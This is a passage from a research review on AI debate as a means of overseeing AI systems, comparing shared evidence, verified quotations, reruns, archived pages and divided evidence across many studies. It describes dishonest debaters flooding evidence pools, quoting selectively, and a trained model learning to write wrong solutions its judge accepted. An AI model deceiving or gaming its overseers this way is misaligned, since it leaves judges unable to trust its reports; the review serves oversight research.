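Ning and colleagues judge the adaptive rule the weakest and say its errors came mainly from cases where the agents agreed on a wrong answer in the first round and then had no chance to correct it. But the averages hardly differ. On true claims, the adaptive rule scored 0.84 and the others each scored 0.85. The timing of searches seems to matter less than whether the agents can search at all.

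When Ning and colleagues took search away from a version of the system using a smaller model, the share of false claims it caught fell from 76% to 52% on BingCheck and from 75% to 48% on FacToolQA. Its F1 score on true claims fell much less, from 0.88 to 0.84 on both. Losing search therefore mainly weakened the system's ability to catch false claims, which is what an honest debater must do against a liar. In the earlier example of 200 debates, a fall from 75% to 50% in the share of lies exposed would reduce the chance that an unrefuted report is true from 80% to 67%. The two collections contain only 42 and 56 false claims, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The agents were also cooperating, with no reason to mislead one another, and all of them lost search together.

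### The COVID-19 study

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports the largest relevant experiment with human judges. The judges were Americans with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19, and they assessed claims such as whether hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. GPT-4o played the consultants and the debaters in 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debate sessions, each with three rounds of argument. The judges' final accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy.

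Debate also made the judges' confidence better calibrated. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is lower when people are confident about answers they get right and doubtful about those they get wrong. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 over a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 over a consultancy. Compared with consultancy, debate raised accuracy by 15.2 percentage points among judges with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among skeptics, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

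According to the appendix, Rahman and colleagues took the top 15 results from a Google search for each claim and added them to the debaters' prompts. The results included reliable sources supporting the true version of the claim and misinformation supporting the false version. Both debaters had the same instructions, with a space for "available reference sources". The most natural reading is that both got the same sources, but the appendix doesn't say so, and the researchers could have filled the space differently for each debater. Either way, the study can't show how much sharing the sources contributed, because it had no condition in which only one side had them.

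Debaters could not check the original pages either. They had equal access, but only to search snippets that GPT-4o had expanded into longer passages. The researchers took care to keep these passages faithful, but a debater had no way to find a mistake in one.

There are other reasons to doubt that debaters checking each other explains the whole ten-point lead. The judges could not open the sources, so they relied on the evidence presented to them, which came from both sides in a debate but only one in a consultancy. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrank in earlier experiments when judges could read the text themselves, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

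The debate and consultancy judges were not quite comparable. Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the 68 consultancy judges to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 had also had practice. The groups' similar initial Brier scores suggest that the debate judges didn't start with better-informed opinions, but careful readers may benefit more from any procedure.

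Some of the debaters' behaviour fits the case for common evidence, because debaters with sources seem to use them against each other. Two AI models searched the transcripts for persuasion strategies, and both found the use of conflicting evidence in about 67% of debates, compared with 43% to 56% of consultancies.

### Skill, flooding and selection

Two debaters with the same search tool may still differ in how well they use it. Using the same model for both removes most differences in general ability, but the two sides have different jobs. Carro and colleagues note that a debater defending a false statement has to argue against its own knowledge and construct evidence for its case, so its accuracy on the subject poorly predicts how well it will debate. Rahman and colleagues found plenty of reliable sources, but often had to search unreliable websites or low-ranked results to find misinformation.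 Searching may therefore favour the honest side on a well-documented subject. But the only page about an obscure subject may be wrong, and a debater may need an unusual query to find the correction.

The common-oracle theory does not account for the fact that a debater has to know what to ask, even if the oracle gives everyone the same answers. Disclosure helps, because both debaters can use what a skilful search by either one finds. It may also make debaters reluctant to search, since the opponent will see anything damaging they find, and a dishonest debater has more to fear from this than an honest one. An operator could require each side to make a minimum number of searches, as in the mandatory rule, but a debater that wants to find nothing could meet the requirement with useless queries.

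Unequal budgets are an easier problem in theory than unequal skill. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocols so that the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. Its budget would then have to be sufficient, but not necessarily equal to its opponent's. But the guarantee only covers questions whose answers the debaters can justify in explicit steps, and the honest debater still needs access to the oracle. No comparable result establishes how large a budget is enough for an open-ended search through documents.

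One practical approach is to match budgets, giving both debaters the same number of searches and pages and the same computing time. The allowance for Buhl and colleagues' second debater suggests that requiring equal budgets may be too strict. Finding a flaw can take more work than hiding one, so a critic with the same budget could run out first.

A debater can exploit this difference by flooding the pool with 500 documents and relying on only a handful, so that its opponent must read them all or risk missing something. MAD-Fact's ban on repeated queries would not stop this, because a debater can reword each query. Barnes and colleagues found the same weakness with very large arguments.

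The protocol of Li and colleagues handles flooding well where it applies. If a debater claims that a clear majority of 500 documents support it, the opponent can check a sample, so the number of documents makes no difference. If the claim depends on all 500 being sound, the opponent can object that the claim is too sensitive. But most arguments have no agreed rule for combining the evidence, so nobody could calculate ρ for them. In those cases the operator would have to cap the number of documents each side may add and increase the opponent's reading budget with each addition. Debaters should also have to identify the passage they rely on, and should not be allowed to add material after the opponent's last turn.

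Whoever selects the shared documents can decide the debate before it starts. If a fixed corpus leaves out the study that refutes a claim, neither debater can cite it. Including too much of one kind of material also affects the debate. Rahman and colleagues searched for misinformation so that the false side would have something to cite, which made the contest fairer than an ordinary search would have, but also gave the judge a stronger case for the false answer. Letting both debaters add outside documents, under the same cap and with immediate disclosure, would weaken the selector's influence, but it would also bring back some of the problems with search skill and flooding that a fixed corpus avoids.

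A common pool may also lose the independent knowledge that two separately informed debaters could bring, which is the main argument for giving them different evidence. The pool cannot include a medical file that only one debater may lawfully read. If all exhibits must come from the pool, an honest debater whose best evidence is in that file has to argue without it.

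## The case for authenticating each piece of evidence

When evidence cannot go into a shared pool, an operator can authenticate it instead. On this view, access can stay unequal as long as software confirms that each piece of evidence is genuine before it is presented to the judge as fact. The software must be able to read the source, even if the opponent cannot.

In the earlier example of 200 debates, software that repeated every tool call would confirm the 100 true reports and reject the 100 false ones, however weak the opponent was. It would also protect an honest debater who alone had the tool, since a dishonest opponent gains nothing by denying a result the judge knows is real. Giving both debaters the tool can provide the same protection, but only if the opponent is skilful enough to find a lie and explain it.

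Software suits this job because it can check in a fraction of a second whether a document contains a given sentence, and the check requires no knowledge of the subject.

### How a verified quote works

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes a simple tool of this kind. The debaters were versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 that could read a long text. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, saw only a question about the text, two possible answers and an argument for each. The tool worked in four steps:

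1. The debater puts each quotation between special tags.
2. A program searches the text for the tagged words, using a fairly strict match.
3. The program labels the quotation "verified" if it finds the words and "unverified" if it does not.
4. The judge reads the labelled arguments, with instructions to trust only verified quotations and to distrust any that a debater has left untagged.

One story contains the sentence "Blote directed the machine as it swooped smoothly toward the flat roof Dan indicated." A debater copied it exactly, and the program verified the quotation. If the debater had written "towards" instead of "toward", a strict match would have failed, although the meaning is the same. The tool labels a harmless slip like this the same way as an invented quotation.

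A failed match can hurt the honest side. The question about this story was where Dan took Blote, and the correct answer was a prison. The debater defending that answer relied mainly on a quotation in which the machine passes through a barred door, but the program marked the quotation as unverified. The opponent, who argued for a time machine factory, had three quotations, all verified. The judge could not tell whether the honest debater had miscopied a word or made up the scene.

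The operator could reduce such accidents by returning a failed quotation to the debater for correction before the judge reads it. Radhakrishnan's debaters could not make corrections, because each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a similar tool in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but ran three rounds and showed debaters the labels on their earlier quotations. Their program also ignored punctuation and capital letters, so a missing comma would not make a quotation fail, though "towards" still would.

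Labels do not help if the judge ignores them. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to. A strict version of the authentication view would therefore have the software withhold such quotations, which would make the chance to correct them more important.

The program must also get its text from a source the debater doesn't control. Otherwise, the debater can write a fake document and quote it accurately. For a hospital record, the operator's software would have to read the file in the hospital's own system. It could then confirm the quotation without showing the rest of the file to the opponent or the judge.

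### The hidden-passage experiments

Researchers have tested verified quotes mainly by hiding a text from the judge. They usually took the text from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They mostly chose science-fiction stories, so that judges could not rely on what they already knew, and kept only the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer for each question.

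In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human debaters, most of them students from New York University's debate team. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. A consultant, who had no opponent, got twice as much of both. Without a limit on quotation, debaters might have shown the judge the whole story. In practice, they revealed 3.5% of it on average.

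Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, with both people and AI models as judges. They limited debaters to 150 words per argument and consultants to 300, so that judges read about the same amount either way. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer in these experiments.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
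| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2, trained | AI, trained | 67% | Not tested | 78% |

Michael and colleagues asked judges how likely each answer was before each debate began, though they did not test judges without help. In 91% of debates, the judge gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, little better than a guess. GPT-4 did badly as a debater in their experiment partly because it used quotations poorly. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was text it had already used.

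*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the design to two more kinds of hidden text, Wikipedia articles and expert explanations of very hard science questions. The Google DeepMind researchers behind it had to change the word "quote" in their instructions to "passage", because the models kept looking for lines of dialogue. Most judges did better after debate than after consultancy or with no help, but the weakest judge did no better after debate than with no help. All the judges did best when they could read the text themselves. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a further gain on long-passage questions from training debaters against copies of themselves. Debate without hidden passages depends more on how capable the judge is, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak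 judge?*

It is hard to say how much of the benefit came from verification. When Khan and colleagues let debaters argue but not quote, the AI judge became less accurate, since a dishonest debater could lie more easily. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote. But the quotations were the only part of the story the judge could see, so removing them does not separate the value of checking the text from the value of reading it. Khan and colleagues write that their results apply only where debaters can present verified evidence, because otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct. The Google DeepMind researchers suggest that quotation, more than argument, may explain the judges' accuracy on QuALITY. They also doubt that people supervising much more capable AI systems would have such a tool.

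These experiments show that verified quotes help an uninformed judge. Both debaters had read the same passage in every debate, so the experiments do not show that verified quotes make up for unequal access between the debaters.

The consultancies come closer to an access gap because only the consultant has read the text, though the software still verifies the quotations. In the experiment with human debaters, consultants gave judges 402 characters of verified text per round, compared with 362 from two debaters together. Even so, consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

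Khan and colleagues read the transcripts for every wrong verdict by their human judges. In 74% of the errors after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted real passages that seemed to support them and avoided passages that would have proved them wrong. In 67% of the errors after debate, the honest debater, who had read the story, chose its quotations badly, often overlooking one that would have settled the question.

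Verified quotes may even widen an access gap. If only one debater can read the source, the other can't produce verified quotes, and a judge who trusts nothing else will discount that debater's claims about the text. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, 81% of respondents said they relied mostly on quotes.

The operator could let the debater without access send its own queries to the checking software. For example, the debater might ask whether a patient's file contains the word "penicillin" and have the software show the judge any sentence that includes it. This would help the debater find contrary evidence, but each answer reveals something about the file, and a debater that hasn't seen the file may not know which words to try.

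### Rerunning code

None of the hidden-passage experiments let debaters run code. The Google DeepMind researchers suggested code execution as future work, and Khan and colleagues expected that debates might need simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. Both would require a different kind of check, since software cannot verify a program's output by looking it up in a document.

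The natural equivalent is to run the program again. Suppose a debater reports that a medicine lowered blood pressure by eight points in a trial. To repeat the analysis, a neutral system needs a record with three parts:

- **Input:** the exact program and the data it used.
- **Environment:** the versions of the software, the settings, and any random seed, which is a number that fixes the program's random choices.
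- **Output:** everything the program returned, including the figure that the debater reported.

If the system runs the program and gets two instead of eight, it has detected a false report without the opponent's help. If it gets eight, the judge can rely on the arithmetic even though the opponent has never seen the data. The data must come from the trial's organisers, because a program run on invented data will return the same false result every time.

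Some programs, such as simulations of random events, give slightly different answers on each run. The operator has to decide in advance how large a difference to accept. Rerunning a program with its original seed will reproduce a result even if it was due to luck, so the system should also try several new seeds.

A twelve-hour analysis may take another twelve hours to repeat, so an operator might check only some of the results. Rerunning one in five at random would expose 20% of the false reports, and in the earlier example a report that was not exposed would have only a 56% chance of being true. The operator would usually do better to let the judge pick the results on which the verdict depends. The debaters should not know beforehand which results the judge will pick.

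Many tool results cannot be checked by rerunning the tool. A physical experiment or sensor reading happens once, and repeating it, where possible, produces new evidence rather than confirming the old reading. A search engine may return different results tomorrow. A company may have updated the AI model that a debater consulted, or deleted the data, as the developers would when they reset the datacentre in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues. Interviews have the same problem, because people change their minds and remember what they said before.

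In these cases the operator has to record the result as the tool returns it, where the debater cannot change it. The record would show that the tool gave that answer, but not that the sensor was working. A signed output would let people outside the operator's system also check that the answer came from the tool.

The operator should record every run, including those the debater does not mention. If the debater picked one result out of twenty, a rerun would confirm that result without revealing the other nineteen.

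### Storing pages

For search, the equivalent of a rerun is to save a dated copy of each page when the debater opens it and check quotations against that copy. The live page may later change or disappear, or the website may block automated visitors.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show how much a later check can miss. They asked ten AI models with web search 11,200 questions from online communities, then tried to download every page the models cited. They succeeded with only 58.3% of the 396,670 addresses. Failures were most common on forums and question-and-answer sites, which often block automated downloads. A debater that relied on such a page would have been more likely than average to escape the check.

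Storing a copy of the page also stops a dishonest debater from excusing a dead link by saying that the page was there yesterday. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguished vanished pages from invented ones by looking up each broken address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It counted an address as invented if the archive had never saved a page there.

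Across ten models and research agents, 5% to 18% of the cited addresses did not load, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. OpenAI's research agent had a fairly high share of broken links, 10.1%, but about two-thirds of them had once led to real pages. For four of OpenAI's other models, the archive had no record of any of the broken addresses. The archive misses some real pages, so a missing record does not prove that an address was invented. A copy that the operator saved during the debate would show that the page was real.

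### Mandatory citation

A text match can check only quotations, but debaters also summarise, combine facts from several pages and draw conclusions. Mandatory citation covers more of what they write. Under this rule, a factual claim counts only if it points to a source that can be looked up.

DeepDebater, a system described in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025), follows a strict version of the rule. It takes part in policy debate, an American school and college activity in which one team proposes a plan and the other attacks it. The system must be able to trace every substantive claim to a collection of more than 3 million "cards". Each card contains a quotation from a published source, a full citation, and a short claim, called a tag, that the quotation is meant to support. The quotation is often several pages long, with the important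 words highlighted. Teams of AI agents search the cards by keyword, often going through hundreds for a single argument, and criticise one another's choices.

Five experienced debate coaches rated arguments by DeepDebater and by people, without knowing which were which. They gave DeepDebater's tags an average of 4.81 out of 5 for how well they summarised the cards, and the human tags 4.05. Each test used only three arguments of each kind, so this is weak evidence that the system is better than people, but it suggests that an AI debater can work under a strict citation rule without misreporting its cards.

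The score does not measure whether the card fairly represents its source article. People prepared these cards for tournaments, so whoever chose the quotation and highlighted the useful parts usually wanted to win. Roush and colleagues also ran 20 simulated debates, with an AI judge, in which DeepDebater faced cases written by people. It won eight of the ten debates in which it defended a plan and nine of the ten in which it attacked one. These results give little reason to think that mandatory citation makes a false position hard to defend, although good evidence may exist on both sides of a policy question.

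DeepDebater's opponents can search the same cards. A debater that cannot open the cited source benefits from the rule only if someone else checks whether the source supports the claim.

### How often citations hold up

Software is very effective at checking whether a source exists. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests web addresses, and let them correct their citations before finishing an answer. The share of addresses that did not load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

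The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because of a paywall or a block on automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of them in a real browser, 89% were live or probably reachable by a person. A strict operator would still have to exclude them, or else a dishonest debater could choose pages that the software could not open. In a separate test, many of the sites that blocked automated visitors belonged to academic publishers, so excluding such pages would deprive an honest debater of some of its best sources.

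A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions and had an AI grader compare each claim with the page cited for it. More than 94% of the links from the leading models worked, and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

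As the models searched more, the pages they cited supported a smaller percentage of their claims. The table shows this percentage for each maximum number of tool calls that Onweller and colleagues tested.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up their sources when they have too many to keep track of. In a debate, the side with more search access could therefore produce longer and more impressive lists of citations that support its claims less well, even without intending to mislead. An opponent without search would see how long the list was but couldn't check whether the citations supported the claims.

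Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. The grader failed a claim if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage had to support every earlier sentence without its own citation, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover.

Seo and colleagues found fewer failures, but in 30.6% of the 761,495 citations they could assess, the answer still seriously distorted the source or made a claim with no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, and newer ones may cite more accurately.

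Checking support is also harder to automate than matching text, because it takes judgement. Seo and colleagues used an AI grader whose ratings agreed well with those of three people (0.79 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the models it graded had no incentive to fool it. A debater that wins by getting claims past a grader may learn to word them to fool it, just as the model Kenton and colleagues trained learned to write wrong solutions that its judge accepted. An exact text match is much harder to fool, but it shows only that the quoted words appear in the source.

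### What a match proves

A match proves that the words occur in the source, but not that the source is right or complete, or that the debater has used it fairly.

Seo and colleagues judged 27.1% of the models' citations unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited in answer to a medical question. Whether a source was suitable was largely independent of whether the model represented it faithfully. GPT-5 misrepresented the source in 42.3% of its citations, but only 8.0% of its citations came from unsuitable sources. Claude Haiku misrepresented the source in only 12.3% of its citations, but 30.1% came from unsuitable sources. Strict quotation rules would therefore help far more with GPT-5's main weakness than with Claude Haiku's.

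Differences between the companies that supplied the models accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality. Seo and colleagues think this is largely because each company has its own search system. If they are right, two debaters with identical weights but different search tools could bring the judge evidence of very different quality, even if every quotation passed a text match.

A source can also be sound but incomplete. The sentence after a verified quotation may retract the quoted claim, and genuine evidence can mislead through many other kinds of omission and framing.

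An opponent without access to the source can sometimes expose a misused quotation. Another of Radhakrishnan's debates was about whether a character called Johnny was amused by an old woman's tricks. One debater quoted the line "Johnny laughed" as his reaction to her trick with some family photographs, then two paragraphs later quoted the same line as his reaction to her fooling a band of pirates. The software verified the quotation both times because the words were in the story. An opponent who had never read the story could have pointed out the repetition and asked which trick Johnny was laughing at.

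## The case for letting debaters hold different evidence

Two debaters that have read the same documents and learned the same facts have little to tell each other. On this view, giving both sides identical evidence removes the main benefit of having two sides. A debater that has read a hospital's records can correct one that has read only the published trials, and vice versa. If both have read everything, they may make the same argument with the same mistakes.

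### The value of private knowledge

Young describes this idea geometrically. Everything a model knows forms a region of an abstract space, and the ideal answer is an arrow of length 1. The model's best possible score is the length of the arrow's shadow on that region, which is 1 if the model has all the relevant knowledge and 0 if it has none.

Call the stronger model's best score *K*. The weaker model may know some relevant things that the stronger one does not. This extra knowledge lies at right angles to the stronger model's region, and the arrow's shadow on it has length η, the private information value. If a debate pools everything the two models know, Pythagoras's theorem gives a joint score of √(*K*² + η²). The debate advantage is the improvement over the stronger model alone:

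Δ = √(*K*² + η²) − *K*

If *K* is 0.6 and η is 0.1, the advantage is only 0.008, which would hardly justify running a second model. If η rises to 0.6 with *K* unchanged, the advantage is 0.249. Increasing private information sixfold therefore increases the advantage about thirtyfold.

If the two models have identical knowledge, η is 0 and debate has no advantage over reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a single model grades its own answers against written principles. Young argues that giving both debaters the same weights, as Irving and colleagues recommended, therefore removes the reason to hold a debate.

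When two models have no knowledge in common, η equals the weaker model's own best score, which cannot exceed *K*, so the formula gives an advantage of at most (√2 − 1)*K*, or about 41% of what the stronger model achieves alone. This contradicts Young, who also writes that the advantage grows without bound as the models become completely different.

### How the incentive to win prevents pooling

The formula gives the value of pooled knowledge, but a debater may prefer to keep its knowledge to itself. Young studies this with a game in which each debater either contributes its best private knowledge or holds back and argues for its own position. The joint score is *R* if both contribute, *P* if both hold back and *S* if only one contributes, with *R* > *P* > *S*. Each debater receives the joint score, plus a bonus λ if it holds back. The bonus represents the incentive to win.

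Suppose *R* = 1, *P* = 0.7 and *S* = 0.2. If λ is 0.2, the first debater gets 1 when both contribute and 0.9 when both hold back, so it contributes, and the second debater does too. If λ is 0.4, the first debater gets 1.1 when both hold back, so it holds back. The second debater would have contributed if the first had, but now has no reason to.

The threshold is *R* − *P*, the amount pooling adds to the joint score, which is 0.3 in this example. When two debaters have only a little to teach each other, even a weak incentive to win will stop them from pooling.

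Young's game is more favorable to debate than the real procedure would be, because both debaters benefit from a good joint answer. In an ordinary debate, they get no reward for the quality of what they produce together.

Young also models how debaters pool their private facts round by round. If one debater discloses its most useful fact in each round, the other learns them all in as many rounds as there are facts. If it discloses facts that are only a tenth as useful, this could take about ten times as long. If it discloses only irrelevant facts, η stays at its starting value however long the debate lasts.

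### What the theorem leaves out

Young defines the result of a debate as the best answer that the two models' combined knowledge allows, so the theorem gives the value of pooling that knowledge but does not show that debate pools any of it. Experiments have not settled this either. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lists as a limitation that it did not show debate extracting all the knowledge that debaters hold.

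The theorem also assumes a judge who scores every answer perfectly, which undermines the claim that identical debaters achieve nothing. In the prime-counting example, both debaters know everything, yet the judge still needs the second one to point out the false half. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained also helped its judge, although it shared its weights with the model it criticised. Young's formula leaves out this benefit because a perfect judge would not need the help.

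Young's regions represent what models learned in training. Two copies of one model have the same region, so the formula gives them no advantage even if one can search the web and the other can read a patient's file. A natural extension would count each document a debater reads as new knowledge. But this would not account for debaters who lie about a document, because Young's debaters can only withhold what they know.

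The theorem offers even less support for giving one debater more access than the other. Even in Young's example of "one-sided" knowledge, both models have private knowledge. Each scores about 0.71 alone, and together they score 1. If one debater knew everything its opponent knew and more, η would be 0 and the debate advantage would vanish. This is the case when two copies of a model debate and only one has a search tool. Extended to tools, the argument favours giving the debaters *different* tools.

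### Four systems that divide the evidence

Several research teams have deliberately given the agents in their systems different material to read. The most informative comparison is with a version of the same system in which every agent reads everything.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, made this comparison with the forecasting system InfoDelphi. They took 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and collected up to 30 documents for each. All three agents read the half that a keyword ranking rates most relevant. The system divides the rest among them, so with 30 documents each agent reads 15 shared ones and 5 of its own. Each agent gives a probability and its reasons, reads what the others wrote, and revises its forecast. The final forecast gives more weight to agents whose probabilities are further from 50%.

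| Version of InfoDelphi | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: half the documents shared, two rounds | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| All documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Only 30% of documents shared | 0.191 | 75.5% |
| Documents divided at random, not by relevance | 0.188 | 76.2% |
| Agents exchange probabilities without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| One round, no exchange | 0.206 | 74.1% |
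| Three rounds | 0.196 | 75.7% |

Private documents should help because they make the agents' mistakes more independent. If shared and private evidence are equally noisy, and the agents share a fraction *s* of it, the correlation between two agents' errors is

*s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

This falls from 1 when they share everything to 0.5 when they share 50%, and to about 0.16 when they share 30%. But the forecasts were worse at 30% than at 50%. Li, Tao and colleagues think agents with too little common ground struggle to interpret one another's reasons. If so, debaters need a substantial shared pool of evidence even when private evidence is useful.

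The benefit of private documents is less certain than it appears from the table. Li, Tao and colleagues ran the standard version three times with the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the Brier score averaged 0.189 (standard deviation 0.009), close to the 0.193 reported for the version with everything shared. Exchanging reasons seems to matter more than dividing the documents.

One of their examples shows both the benefit and the risk of relying on another agent's evidence. Three agents estimated the probability that buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to the sale of a cryptocurrency called Monad. Two had read about record demand and gave 97% and 93%. The third had a page from the exchange Coinbase showing commitments of $276 million, and gave 1%. After reading its reasons, the other two correctly dropped to 1%. But neither had the page itself, and an agent that had invented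 the figure might have persuaded them just as easily. Li, Tao and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive but flawed reasons could spread errors in this way.

In another of their examples, an agent cited a market page that already showed how the question had resolved, so at least part of that success came from a leaked answer.

*Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing an access gap. Its goal was to improve retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using documents that a system fetches. In the first stage of its system, Debate-Augmented RAG, agents argue over whether the search queries are good enough. In the second, a proponent answers from the retrieved text and a challenger answers from memory. They exchange answers for three rounds, and a judge chooses between their final answers without seeing the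 retrieved text.

Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which every agent could read the text. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one on 500 questions per collection.

| Collection | Ordinary RAG | Only the proponent reads the text | All agents read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.2 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8 | 60.8 | 57.4 |
| PopQA | 37.6 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
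| 2WikiMultihopQA | 14.8 | 28.8 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA | 25.8 | 30.8 | 30.0 |
| StrategyQA | 62.6 | 69.2 | 68.2 |

Withholding the text from the challenger helped on every dataset, although only the difference on 2WikiMultihopQA is unlikely to be due to chance. On Natural Questions, the whole procedure did slightly worse than ordinary RAG.

A challenger without the text can help because a bad search does not mislead it. The retrieved documents did not contain the answer to 338 of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions, and the second-stage debate raised accuracy on these from 7.1% to 19.2%. A challenger can also help when its own answer is wrong. One question asked whom the character Fez marries in the sitcom *That '70s Show*. The proponent misread its documents and answered Nina, while the challenger remembered Jackie. When the proponent went back to the text to reply, it found the correct answer, Laurie,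 and the challenger then agreed.

This result complicates the case for equal access, because an opponent that had read nothing was more useful than one that had read the same flawed documents. But the proponent was trying to get the answer right. If it had wanted to defend Nina, the challenger could not have pointed to the sentence about Laurie.

In Tool-MAD, Jeong and colleagues' fact-checking system, one agent normally has Wikipedia and the other has the live web. This mixed pair classified an average of 71.0% of claims correctly, about eight percentage points more than two agents with the same tool. Jeong and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of evidence. But they did not test a pair in which both agents had both tools, so the gain may come from having two sources rather than from dividing them between the agents.

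The Tool-MAD paper compares its system with MADKE, an earlier system whose agents all read one set of documents collected before the discussion. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, MADKE averaged 68.0%, three points lower than Tool-MAD. With Llama-3.3-70B, Tool-MAD averaged 74.0% and MADKE 56.5%. The disadvantage of a fixed common pool may therefore depend heavily on the underlying model.

MADAM-RAG, the system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), divides the evidence completely by giving each agent a single document. Another model, the aggregator, combines the agents' answers and explains its conclusion, and the agents can revise their answers in up to three rounds. If the question is when Michael Jordan was born, one agent may have a page about the basketball player, born in 1963, another a page about a professor of the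 same name, born in 1956, and a third a page with a false date. The aggregator should report both correct dates and drop the false one.

The table compares MADAM-RAG with a single model that reads all the documents at once. FaithEval tests resistance to false documents. RAMDocs, which Wang and colleagues built, combines false documents, irrelevant documents and questions with several correct answers. A response counts only if it includes every correct answer and no false ones.

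| Model | FaithEval, one reader | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, one reader | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3 | 43.1 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5 | 57.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

When agents read documents separately, even a lone document has an agent to argue for it, so a larger number of opposing documents is less likely to outweigh it. This could help an honest debater whose opponent floods a shared pool with documents. MADAM-RAG stayed more accurate than the other methods when Wang and colleagues added up to three false documents per question, but its accuracy still fell. They did not test several agents that each read every document, so some of MADAM-RAG's advantage may come from having more agents.

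### When agents keep facts to themselves

All four systems make their agents state an answer for others to consider, and none rewards an agent for winning. Even the proponent and challenger in Debate-Augmented RAG can adopt each other's answers. Agents seem most likely to share private evidence under these conditions, but cooperating agents often fail to do so.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with the hidden profile, a method from social psychology. Every member of a group receives shared facts that favour a wrong choice, plus a fact that nobody else has. The group can identify the right choice only by combining these private facts.

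In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. The facts they all share make West City and East Town look attractive, and include a mudslide on the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know about a supply truck that was heading for the East Town tunnel and a fire that blocks the tunnel. North Hill, which people can also reach by road, is the right choice.

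Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups with the facts divided among their members reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Li, Naito and Shirado also gave three of the tasks to groups of people.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

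The scores before discussion are low by design because the researchers kept only automatically generated tasks that agents could not solve from their own facts. The small gain from discussion is more informative. The agents could use a private fact once somebody mentioned it, but they rarely asked what the others knew, and larger groups did worse. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a similar habit in human groups, which spend much more time on facts they all know than on facts only one member knows.

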